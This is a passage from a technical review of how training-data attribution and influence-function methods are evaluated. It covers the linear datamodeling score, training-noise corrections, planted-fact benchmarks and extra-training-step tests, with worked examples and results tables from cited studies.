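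Hanawa and colleagues classify both tests as tests of plausibility and defend them on that basis. They cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues showing that people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A strange explanation could therefore make users reject a model whose predictions are correct. This is a real problem, but it justifies rejecting strange explanations only when the explanation method causes the strangeness. If the model does confuse cats with dogs, users can learn something important from seeing a dog as the explanation for "cat", but that explanation fails the test.

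The test would come closer to checking the intended claim if the evaluator ran the model on the training example and compared that prediction, rather than the example's label, with the prediction for the query. A picture labelled "dog" would then pass if the model classified both it and the query as cats. The evaluator can make a finer comparison using the full list of class probabilities, since the model may classify two photographs as cats but assign them different probabilities of being dogs. A method could no longer pass just by choosing examples whose labels match the prediction, though the test still couldn't show that the model reached both predictions for the same reasons.

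## Testing influence scores by retraining the model

An influence score predicts how a model's output for a query would change if the model were retrained without a certain training example. In a data-removal test, the evaluator does that retraining and compares the new output with the original. The result depends on how many examples the evaluator removes, how many times they repeat the training and how they set up the influence method.

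### Leaving out one example

The leave-one-out test removes one example at a time, retrains the model, and correlates the measured changes with the scores. In the five-example model, the exact contributions of A to E are −1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The influence-function estimates are −0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is 1 even though each non-zero estimate is half the true size, so anyone who needs the sizes should also report the error.

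The three zeros show a more serious weakness, because C, D and E each score 0 only because the other two remain. If the evaluator removes all three, a minimum-norm fit, which chooses the smallest coefficients among equally good ones, sets v to 0, and the prediction falls from 4 to 3. Each zero correctly measures the effect of deleting one example, but it doesn't show that the three together have no effect.

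Heidari, Arefin and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026). They trained small transformers to carry out three additions in a row, where two interchangeable groups of training examples taught each step. The task was to pick four of the twelve groups that together covered all three steps. Picking by leave-one-out effects succeeded for 10% of the problems, compared with 5% for random picks, even though the effects were exact. Picking with a model that included pairwise interaction terms, fitted to the results of retraining on various subsets, succeeded for 90%.

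In larger datasets, the effect of one example can also be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. *RL-IF* (2026) reports this problem for online reinforcement learning, where a model learns from data it collects itself. Its evaluation removes random sets of 4,096 records and retrains the model 32 times for each set, with each retrained model collecting its own later data.

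### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in 2023. It tests influence scores on many examples at once:

1. Draw M random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. *LoRIF* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half the data.
2. Train a new model on each subset, preferably several times with different random seeds, and average the outputs for the query.
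3. Add up the scores of the examples in each subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the averaged outputs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

In symbols, with τᵢ(q) for the score of example i and F(q, S) for the average output of models trained on S,

LDS = average over queries q of Spearman(Σ τᵢ(q) for i in S, F(q, S)), computed across the M subsets.

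The scores have to be contributions. Summing leave-one-out effects instead would reverse the sign of the result.

The five-example model has ten subsets of three examples. With the exact contributions as scores, they give:

| Subset | How many | Output after retraining | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and one of C, D, E | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| A and two of C, D, E | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| B and two of C, D, E | 3 | 5 | 1 |
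| C, D and E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rank correlation is 0.84. The influence function's estimates get the same LDS, because halving every score leaves the ranks unchanged. The LDS is below 1 mainly because of the last row. Without A and B, the coefficient w drops to 0 and the output to 1, yet the scores of C, D and E have the same total as the scores in the first row. Even exact leave-one-out effects therefore don't guarantee a perfect LDS.

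Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues used the test to compare four methods in *Bergson* (2026), which presents a software library for data attribution. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and averaged over 50 queries and 400 retrained models:

| Method | How it estimates influence | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the entire training run | 0.983 |
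| SOURCE | Approximates the run by a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Influence function at the final weights, with approximate curvature | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC shows that summed scores can predict the results of retraining almost perfectly. But the method requires control over the training run, so it can't explain how a published model learned from its original data if only the final weights are available.

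### Removing the top-ranked examples

LDS uses the whole list of scores, while people who read an explanation usually see only the first few examples. The brittleness test checks those top examples by removing the ones that most strongly support a prediction, retraining the model, and seeing whether the predicted class changes. If the ranking is good, removing a few training examples should be enough to change the class.

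Suppose the five-example model classifies any output above 3.5 as "high". The query's output is 4. Removing B, which has the largest contribution, lowers the output to 3 and changes the class. A ranking that started with C, D and E would need three removals to do the same.

With a threshold of 2.5, removing examples in the exact leave-one-out order flips the class only after four removals, when the output reaches 2. B goes first, then C, D and E, and A is last because its contribution is negative. Removing just A and B would lower the output to 1. A pulls the prediction down while B is in the data, but once B is gone, A is the only example that keeps w above 0. A brittleness test may therefore fail because the examples interact, even if the method estimated their individual effects well.

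Quirke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a numerical outcome. They used MAGIC to find the training tokens (words or pieces of words) that most improved a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. The random removal is an essential control because losing any tenth of the data could hurt performance. The large difference is good evidence that the selected tokens mattered as a group, but it doesn't show that MAGIC ranked them correctly.

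### How training noise lowers the score

Two models trained on the same subset can give different outputs because their starting weights or the order of the data differed. An influence method cannot predict this variation, so its LDS comes out too low. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse analysed the effect in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026). For the Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation of the values themselves, they obtain

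measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of seeds per subset and λ is the noise-to-signal ratio. That ratio divides the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance of the average outputs across subsets. The noise is unrelated to the scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. But it increases the variance of the outputs, which is in the denominator of the correlation.

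Vary and colleagues measured λ for three models: an image classifier trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, and the language model BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. With their median values, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as follows:

| Dataset | Median λ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
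| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The two fine-tuned models start from the same pretrained weights in every run, which probably explains their lower noise. Drawing more subsets doesn't remove the distortion, so on CIFAR-10 with five seeds, even a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.77.

MAGIC's Pearson correlation was 0.979, but at the noise level measured for WikiText-2, even perfect scores would reach only 0.85 with one seed per subset. The software of Quirke and colleagues trains deterministically, so every run probably made the same random choices. If so, the test measured how well the scores predict what one particular training run would have produced with different data, which is easier to predict than the average over many possible runs. An evaluation should state which of the two it used.

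Comparing methods within one study is safer than comparing them across studies. For a given query, noise shrinks every method's correlation by the same factor, so it can change the methods' ranking only by chance or when the correlations are averaged over queries.

### Three corrections

The standard way to reduce training noise is to average over more seeds, but with a fixed budget this leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues instead train at least two models per subset, use the differences between them to estimate the noise variance, and subtract the noise's contribution from the variance of the averaged outputs. For example, with λ = 3.43, two seeds per subset and a signal variance of 1, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.50/√2.715 = 0.30. Subtracting the noise's 1.715 from the variance restores the correlation to 0.50.

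The same estimates can be used to reconstruct the five-seed score that other studies report, which is 0.39 here. Reconstructing it from two seeds per subset was as accurate as running all five and took 2 to 5 times fewer retrainings. The reduction in retrainings is larger for a noise-free score. In Vary and colleagues' error bounds, halving the error takes eight times as many retrainings with plain averaging but only four times as many with the correction.

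Their second correction deals with noise in the influence scores. These also depend on the trained model, so researchers often average them over an ensemble of models trained with different seeds. If c is the noise-to-signal ratio of the scores, a small ensemble of K models predicts the correlation for a larger one of E:

correlation with E models = correlation with K models · √((1 + c/K)/(1 + c/E))

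With c = 1, a correlation of 0.30 for two models implies about 0.35 for ten models. Forecasts based on two models (five for one particularly noisy method) came within 0.008 of the measured LDS. An evaluator can therefore find out in advance whether a larger ensemble is worth training.

The third correction is for small numbers of subsets. The Spearman correlation in a small sample is biased, on average by 3(τ − ρ)/(M + 1). Here ρ is the true Spearman correlation and τ is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. If ρ is 0.48 and τ is 0.33, ten subsets give an average of about 0.44. Averaging over thousands of queries reduces random error but not this bias. The corrected estimate,

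((M + 1) · measured Spearman − 3 · measured Kendall)/(M − 2),

needed only 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy of the usual estimate with 96.

The noise corrections apply to Pearson correlations, and converting these to Spearman correlations assumes that the summed scores and outputs are jointly normal. Across 220 settings, the mismatch stayed below 0.006 and was largest on WikiText-2. The larger limitation is scale. The reference results for CIFAR-10 alone required 12,000 trained models, and the largest model in the study, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters. A fivefold saving doesn't make LDS practical for a model that its developers can afford to train only once.

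### When effects don't add up

LDS adds up individual scores, so it can reward only methods whose scores predict joint effects through a sum. Heidari and colleagues give an example in which this is impossible. Training succeeds if the data include at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4:

| Groups in the training data | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 1 (success) |
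| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 0 (failure) |

All four groups play equivalent roles, so each has a Shapley value of ¼. The values of any two groups therefore sum to ½, whether the pair succeeds or fails.

Other scores don't help. Call the total of the four scores T. The sums for the two failing subsets add up to T, so their average is T/2. The four successful subsets form two pairs whose sums also add up to T ({1, 3} with {2, 4}, and {1, 4} with {2, 3}), so their average is T/2 too. The correlation between sums and results is therefore zero unless all four scores are equal, and the same argument applies to their ranks. Even a method that modeled the interactions between groups exactly could get an LDS of zero if it had to output one number per group.

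The Shapley values also do not distinguish this case from one where every group simply adds ¼ to the result. In the second case, however, LDS would be perfect on subsets of different sizes, or after small differences in the scores and effects had broken the ties.

Assuming additivity causes much more error on some tasks than on others. Heidari and colleagues fitted datamodels to the results of 1,024 retrainings on a 24-group version of the addition task, which they designed to contain strong interactions. The linear version had a normalised squared error of 0.669, where always predicting the average would give about 1. The best version with interactions reached 0.071. The difference was much smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on facts about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation on unseen subsets, and a single model with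 interactions explained 67%.

These datamodels were fitted directly to retraining results, so the figures don't measure how accurate influence functions are. But evaluators can fit a linear datamodel to some of the retraining results and test it on the rest to see roughly how well summed scores can predict them. If the datamodel and the influence method both get low correlations, the cause may be interactions between training examples, noise or too few retrainings. If the datamodel does well and the influence method doesn't, the problem is the method's scores.

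### How settings change the result

Most influence methods have settings that users must choose, and these settings can matter more than the choice of method. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested this in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), using 50 retrained models per experiment. For one version of the influence function, raising the regularisation term from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS.

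The influence function divides gradients by the model's curvature, and the regularisation term is a small number added to that curvature before dividing. For example, a model might have a curvature of 1 in one direction of its weights and 0.0001 in another. Without regularisation, a training example with a gradient of 1 in the first direction gets an estimated effect of 1, while an example with a gradient of only 0.01 in the second direction gets 0.01/0.0001 = 100 and dominates the ranking. Adding 0.01 to both curvatures makes each effect about 0.99.

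The best settings also depend on the task and on each other. Scores computed from the model after five rounds of training did best on handwritten digits but poorly on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. For TRAK, a method that compresses gradients to save memory, earlier work had found that keeping more of the gradient could, surprisingly, lower the LDS. Wang and colleagues traced this to insufficient regularisation. With a suitable regularisation strength, keeping more of the gradient improved the LDS.

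Tuning by LDS takes a lot of computation because the evaluator must first retrain the model on many subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore derive an indicator for choosing the regularisation term without retraining, and report that it worked well in several settings. An evaluator who tunes by LDS should use different retrained models for the final test. Every method should also get the same opportunity for tuning, since a new method may otherwise win only because its inventors tuned it more carefully than its competitors.

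Published scores for the same method can differ considerably with the experimental setup. Vary and colleagues report an LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 and WikiText-2, while Quirke and colleagues report 0.257 on what looks like the same task. The higher figure comes from averaging influence scores over ten models and outputs over five seeds, and the two studies also used different training settings.

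### Do influence functions predict retraining?

Researchers have argued since 2020 about whether influence functions work for neural networks at all. Koh and Liang brought the technique into machine learning in 2017. Its estimates match the results of retraining well for logistic regression with regularisation, but Basu and colleagues found that they often don't for deep networks, and called the estimates "fragile" and "erroneous".

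Bae, Ng and colleagues replied in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the estimates are accurate but answer a different question. They split the mismatch into five parts:

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining begins with the original starting weights, while the influence function describes changes near the final ones |
| Proximity gap | The regularisation term keeps the estimated weights close to the final ones |
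| Non-convergence gap | Most training stops early, so part of the change after a deletion is just further training |
| Linearisation error | The formula treats the response to a deletion as a straight line |
| Solver error | Computing the formula exactly is too expensive, so programs approximate it |

In the neural networks Bae and colleagues tested, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. These three reflect a different target, so the researchers call them "gaps". The last two are errors in reaching that target.

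They name that target the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the final weights θˢ and looks for new weights θ that minimise

(1/N) · Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/N) · loss(z) + (μ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

N is the number of training examples, D measures how far a prediction has moved from the original one, z is the deleted example and μ is the regularisation term. The middle term rewards a worse fit to z. The other two terms keep the predictions and the weights near their original values.

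For the five-example model, which is fully trained, the PBRF for deleting A without regularisation gives w = 4, the same as retraining. The two differ if training stops early, for example at w = 2.5. Further training without A would raise w to 4, but 0.5 of that rise would happen even with A in the data. The PBRF is defined to preserve the predictions at w = 2.5, and gives w = 3. The influence function gives 2.75 because it approximates the PBRF with a straight line.

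To test their explanation, Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of the MNIST digits, deleted 20 training examples one at a time, and compared the resulting changes in test loss with the influence estimates. The rank correlations were:

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
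| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, so most of the figures in the two middle columns can't be distinguished from zero. The agreement with the PBRF is much stronger, although LeNet's 0.52 is an imprecise estimate. Grosse, Bae and colleagues later adopted the PBRF as the target for large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

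Bae and colleagues explain the mismatch convincingly, but most readers who learn that a training example "caused" a prediction will probably assume that a model trained without it would have behaved differently. High agreement with the PBRF doesn't support that assumption. Bae and colleagues argue that many applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need exact retraining effects. That is reasonable for those applications, since a person can check a suspicious label directly. The argument is weaker when the explanation is meant to show what would have happened with other data.

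They also found that linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the gaps for most networks. Later work disagrees about how much the computation matters. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that a poor approximation of the curvature calculation can make the scores substantially worse. The large effect of the regularisation term on LDS also suggests that the computation matters. Zhu and Cangelosi's review, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), still lists deep networks as an open challenge for influence functions.

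The LDS results show that influence functions predict the effects of retraining to some extent. EK-FAC's scores of 0.257 and 0.464 are well above zero, and they are measured against the outputs of retrained models rather than the PBRF. These scores are consistent with the near-zero correlations for single deletions, because changing half of the training data has a much larger effect than deleting one example and so stands out more clearly from the training noise. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise further. Although Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply as more examples are removed, influence functions seem better suited to ranking large changes to the data than to estimating the effect of one example.

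A moderate LDS doesn't show whether the top-ranked examples are related to the query. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues examined this in *Under the Influence* (2026) by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, with 68 million to 5.6 billion training tokens. They tested three influence methods on grammatical patterns and factual knowledge. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact in question, and the amount and kind of relevance varied with the setting. An evaluator who rejects every example without an obvious connection to the query would therefore reject some that did affect the model.

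## Testing influence scores without full retraining

Large language models rule out tests that retrain the model hundreds of times. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, note that researchers have computed LDS for smaller language models, but they consider it infeasible to go much further. Evaluators of larger models therefore use cheaper tests:

| Test | Question it answers | Rival that needs no influence score |
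|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled data | Do the scores pick out training examples with wrong labels? | Sort the examples by loss |
| Planted facts | Do the scores find the documents that taught the model an invented fact? | Match words |
| Extra training step | Does more training on the chosen examples change the output for the query? | Match words |
| Data selection or filtering | Does a model do better after training on the chosen examples, or without them? | Choose at random, or use a quality classifier |

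None of these tests directly measures the effect of training the model without an example.

### Mislabelled and unsafe data

In the mislabelling test, the evaluator makes some training labels wrong, trains the model once and ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on their own loss. The evaluator then measures the share of the mislabelled examples that rank in, say, the top tenth.

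Suppose someone enters D's target in the five-example data as 5 instead of 1. Least squares now gives v = 7/3. The influence function estimates an example's effect on its own loss as the squared gradient divided by the curvature, which is 4.7 for D, 1.2 for C and E, and 1 for A and B. D, the mislabeled example, ranks first, but it also ranks first by loss alone (7.1 for D, 1.8 for C and E, and 1 for A and B). Ranking mislabeled examples first therefore shows that the scores find examples the model fits badly, which is useful for cleaning data but doesn't show that the scores can explain a prediction. Large gradients help in this test, unlike in the similarity tests of Hanawa and colleagues.

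Jiao and colleagues ran a similar search for unsafe training data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and gave each method other unsafe examples as queries. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. On the language model Llama 3.1 8B, comparing internal activations scored 0.989, and LESS, which compares the directions of compressed gradients, scored 0.627.

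They then added safe refusals of harmful requests to the harmless data. The two scores fell to 0.585 and 0.372, while WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, hardly changed (0.827 to 0.817). The drop shows that the attribution methods are poor filters, but it is weaker evidence that their influence estimates are wrong, because a refusal probably does strongly affect how the model answers similar requests.

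### Choosing training data

A data-selection test trains a model on the highest-ranked examples and measures how well it does a task. DATE-LM includes this test alongside filtering and tracing facts, and no method wins on all of them:

| Task | Best method | Cosine of gradients | BM25 (word matching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data (1-billion-parameter model, average accuracy) | Classifier for educational text, 50.63% | 50.26% | 50.26% |
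| Choosing fine-tuning data for MMLU, a multi-subject exam (Llama 3 8B, accuracy) | Weighted similarity of activations, 62.4% | 58.4% | 59.5% |
| Filtering unsafe data, with safe refusals added (Llama 3.1 8B, AUPRC) | WildGuard, 0.817 | 0.442 | not tested |
| Finding altered facts (Llama 3.1 8B, recall in the top 50) | Cosine of gradients, 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.313 |

Random choice reached 49.83% in the first row, so the best method gained less than one percentage point over it. On MMLU, three random selections scored between 59.4% and 60.9%, and all three beat selection by the cosine of gradients, which took about eleven times as much computation. Jiao and colleagues also found that the amount of randomness in the selection step could determine whether a method did better or worse than random choice.

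The classifier for educational text evaluates each document without using the model being trained. A method can therefore select good training data without any information about why a model made a prediction, so success at selecting data is weak evidence that a method's explanations are good.

### Planted facts

When evaluators plant made-up facts in the training data, they know which documents taught the model those facts. Quirke and colleagues provide a set of synthetic facts for models that are too large to retrain many times. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also varied one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts from their Controlled Attribution Benchmark.

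One task teaches functions that always return the same value. For example, the function f7 returns v7 for every input, where f7 and v7 are new tokens. Another language model wrote the supporting documents, each about 140 words long, in seven styles such as tutorials and cheat sheets. The queries ask for the output of f7 using wording and input numbers that appear in none of these documents. The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. For instance, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the "Birch" queue, whatever its other properties. The queries for this task describe objects using new nouns and new combinations of properties.

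The main experiments use 50 facts and up to 50 documents per fact. For each setting, Yu and colleagues trained three models with different random seeds, which changed only the order of the data. If a fact has N supporting documents, recall is the share of them that rank among the top N. A random ranking gets about 0.02. On the function task, recall changed as follows with the number of documents per fact:

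| Method | 1 document | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

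Much of TRAK's collapse came from compression, since the version that keeps more of the gradient still found half of the documents at the end. On the sorting task, no gradient method in this comparison scored above 0.32, while BM25 again found everything.

BM25 is a search-engine formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. It succeeds here because each function's name appears in all of its supporting documents and in no others. BM25 takes seconds, whereas the job that computed EK-FAC and two related scores took about 39 hours per model on the largest dataset. But BM25 never runs the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had learned nothing. Its perfect recall shows that matching words is enough to find the supporting documents, and a benchmark where that is true can't show whether a method has measured influence.

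The falling recall of the gradient methods reflects more than poor estimates. Fifty documents about the same function can replace one another, as C, D and E do in the five-example model, so even exact leave-one-out effects might not rank them at the top. The number of repetitions also changed, because Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps. The model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact, but only four times when there were fifty.

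They also added a distractor for every supporting document. Each distractor copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer, but is about a different function. With distractors, TRAK's recall was almost zero and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06, while BM25's averaged 0.96. A distractor can influence a correct answer, although Yu and colleagues say that only the supporting documents can. It can teach the model to complete the query's wording with v7, even though it can't teach the model what f7 returns. A method that ranks a distractor highly may therefore have found a real effect.

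### Why supporting documents rank low

To find out why the supporting documents ranked so low, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into contributions from its tokens. Only a few tokens contained the evidence, and averaging over the whole document diluted their contributions. One supporting document for the sorting task ranked 1,499th of 1,500, and its highest-scoring tokens were irrelevant item names.

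Part of the problem is the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Yu and colleagues replaced it in the scoring of documents with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction but differ in length:

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds)

The words that state a fact contribute less to the influence score when the model has learned that fact well, because cross-entropy multiplies each token's log-odds gradient by one minus the token's probability. Suppose the model gives the answer token in a document a probability of 0.99 and a filler word a probability of 0.40. If their log-odds gradients are equally long, the multipliers are 0.01 and 0.60, so the filler word counts sixty times as much.

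The other fix is to average only the ten highest token scores in each document. The table shows recall averaged over the different numbers of documents per fact:

| Task and method | Cross-entropy, average of all tokens | Log-odds, average of all tokens | Log-odds, sum of all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, dot product | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
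| Functions with distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Functions with distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules, dot product | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Sorting rules, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, changing the loss almost completely solves the function task. With distractors, most of the remaining improvement comes from removing a bias towards short documents. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a supporting document about 240, so averaging the token scores divides the supporting document's evidence by a much larger number. Summing the scores instead corrects most of this bias without discarding any tokens, so dilution by irrelevant tokens is only part of the explanation. On the sorting task, EK-FAC remains far behind BM25 even with both fixes.

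The two fixes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods and all three settings. However, these gains come from unusual models. Fine-tuning on the invented facts lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 16 to 30 points in the three models that Yu and colleagues checked. They also point out that it is hard to choose how many tokens to keep when the right documents are unknown.

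### Stating a fact and causing the model to produce it

Fact-finding tests treat the documents that state a fact as the correct answer. Yu and colleagues checked this assumption by retraining a smaller model, mT5-small, on a public dataset in which each fact comes with a list of the training examples that state it. They chose 50 facts that the model had got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. Each method then chose 11,522 of the 1.56 million training examples to remove, as many as state any of the 50 facts:

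| Examples removed | Share of the stating examples among them | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that state a fact | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| Chosen by BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| Chosen by TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| Chosen by TRAK, with log-odds | 24% | 40 | 11.7 |
| Chosen by EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |
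| Chosen by EK-FAC, with both fixes | 28% | 46 | 13.9 |

Removing every example that stated the facts did much less damage than removing the examples selected with EK-FAC, most of which stated none of the facts. The first two rows are based on three retrainings each and the others on eight, but the gap is far larger than the uncertainty. Yu and colleagues report that Park and colleagues had seen the same pattern on this dataset with BM25 and TRAK.

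A document that states a fact is not necessarily the one that caused the model to produce it. Some of the most influential examples taught the model how to answer a kind of question, such as where someone was born, which explains why accuracy also fell on other facts of the same kind. The model may also have seen some of the facts in its original training data and needed fine-tuning only to learn the answer format. Using invented facts rules out this earlier exposure, but the model still has to learn how to answer the questions.

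The fall in accuracy isn't a perfect measure of influence on a particular fact either, because a method could score well by removing whatever the model needs to answer any question of that kind. For EK-FAC with both fixes, accuracy fell about three times as much on the 50 facts as on similar facts, so its choices did have a specific effect, but evaluators should always report both figures.

Which documents to look for depends on the purpose of the explanation. BM25 is good at finding documents that state a claim, which are what a reader needs to check it. A developer who wants the model to stop making the claim needs the documents that caused it, even if they never mention it.

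Word matching also becomes less reliable when the wording changes. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as "Google" for "Microsoft", and trained models on the altered facts. BM25, a word-matching method, found only 24% to 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while the best gradient methods found 50% to 63%. But on the largest model, comparing internal activations worked about as well as the best gradient method (0.625 against 0.626), so the result doesn't show that finding these documents requires an influence estimate.

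### One extra training step

An extra-training-step test takes the finished model, trains it for one step on the examples a method chose, and measures how the probability of the query's text changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use the version

change = |p_before − p_after| / p_before.

They trained two small language models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books, and had them write the texts to be explained. The averages were:

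| Method | Wikipedia, 1 example | Wikipedia, 10 examples | Books, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6% | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 159.1% | 57.0% | 103.0% |
| TrackStar | 3.9% | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| GECKO (similarity of text embeddings) | 43.5% | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| DABGO (their own method) | 133.8% | 77.7% | 355.1% |

The absolute value omits the direction of the change, so an example that makes the text less likely can count as much as one that makes it more likely. A probability can fall by at most 100% but rise by much more, so a few large rises could account for much of an average such as 355.1%.

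In the five-example model, an extra step on A with a step size of 0.1 lowers w from 3 to 2.8 and the output for the query from 4 to 3.8. A step on B raises the output to 4.2, so both examples score 5%. Although v depends on C, D and E, a step on any of them changes nothing because the model already fits all three exactly. The test can therefore miss data that the model has learned well.

The test is also inherently biased towards DABGO, which trains one copy of the model for ten steps towards the query's text and another for ten steps away from it, then ranks the training examples by the difference in their loss between the two copies. For small steps, training on the query changes an example's loss by about as much as training on the example changes the query's loss, because both changes depend on the dot product of the same two gradients. DABGO rescales the gradients, so the match isn't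 exact, but its score is close to what the test measures.

Berdoz and colleagues checked the test against full retraining. For four texts generated by the book model, they retrained without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss most. This supports their method, but four texts are too few to show how well the extra step predicts retraining in general.

### The few examples that people see

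A method can rank the training data well overall and still choose poor examples to show. On Yu and colleagues' function task, TRAK with the stronger compression ranked a supporting document above a random other document 80% of the time, but its average recall was only 0.36.

The reverse happened with the altered facts in DATE-LM. On Pythia-1B, LESS found 50% of the supporting documents in its top 50, and BM25 found 31%. But both were equally good at ranking one supporting document near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77. This measure averages a score that is 1 if the first supporting document ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on. The difference in recall hardly matters for an explanation that shows a single document.

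Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, propose a score for the chosen set itself, which they call selection relevance. It measures how well the loss gradients of the chosen examples can rebuild the loss gradient of the query:

Selection relevance = E[‖g‖²] / E[‖g − At‖²]

g is the query's gradient, the columns of A are the gradients of the chosen examples, and t contains their weights. The averages are over queries. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. To find them, Schoenegger and Roth solve an ordinary least-squares problem, then move to the nearest weights that satisfy both conditions. This is fast but doesn't always give the best allowed reconstruction. They report the result in decibels, as 10 · log₁₀ of the ratio. A score of 0 dB means the chosen examples reconstruct g no better than a gradient of zero would.

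Suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1), with a squared length of 5, and the chosen examples have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give a reconstruction of (1.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5. The ratio of squared length to squared error is 10, or 10 dB. Near-copies of one example would add little to the reconstruction, so the score measures the set as a whole, unlike a test of one example at a time.

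Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three language models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and explained 1,000 outputs, choosing from about 87,000 training examples. They ranked the examples with LESS, with DataInf (an approximation of influence functions) and with BM25. For sets of ten, the average scores were:

| Selection rule | LESS and DataInf | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute scores | −22.9 to −22.3 dB | 22.2 dB |
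| Balance of score and coverage, chosen from the top 100 | −20.3 to −20.2 dB | 30.0 dB |
| Random choice | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Smallest absolute scores | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

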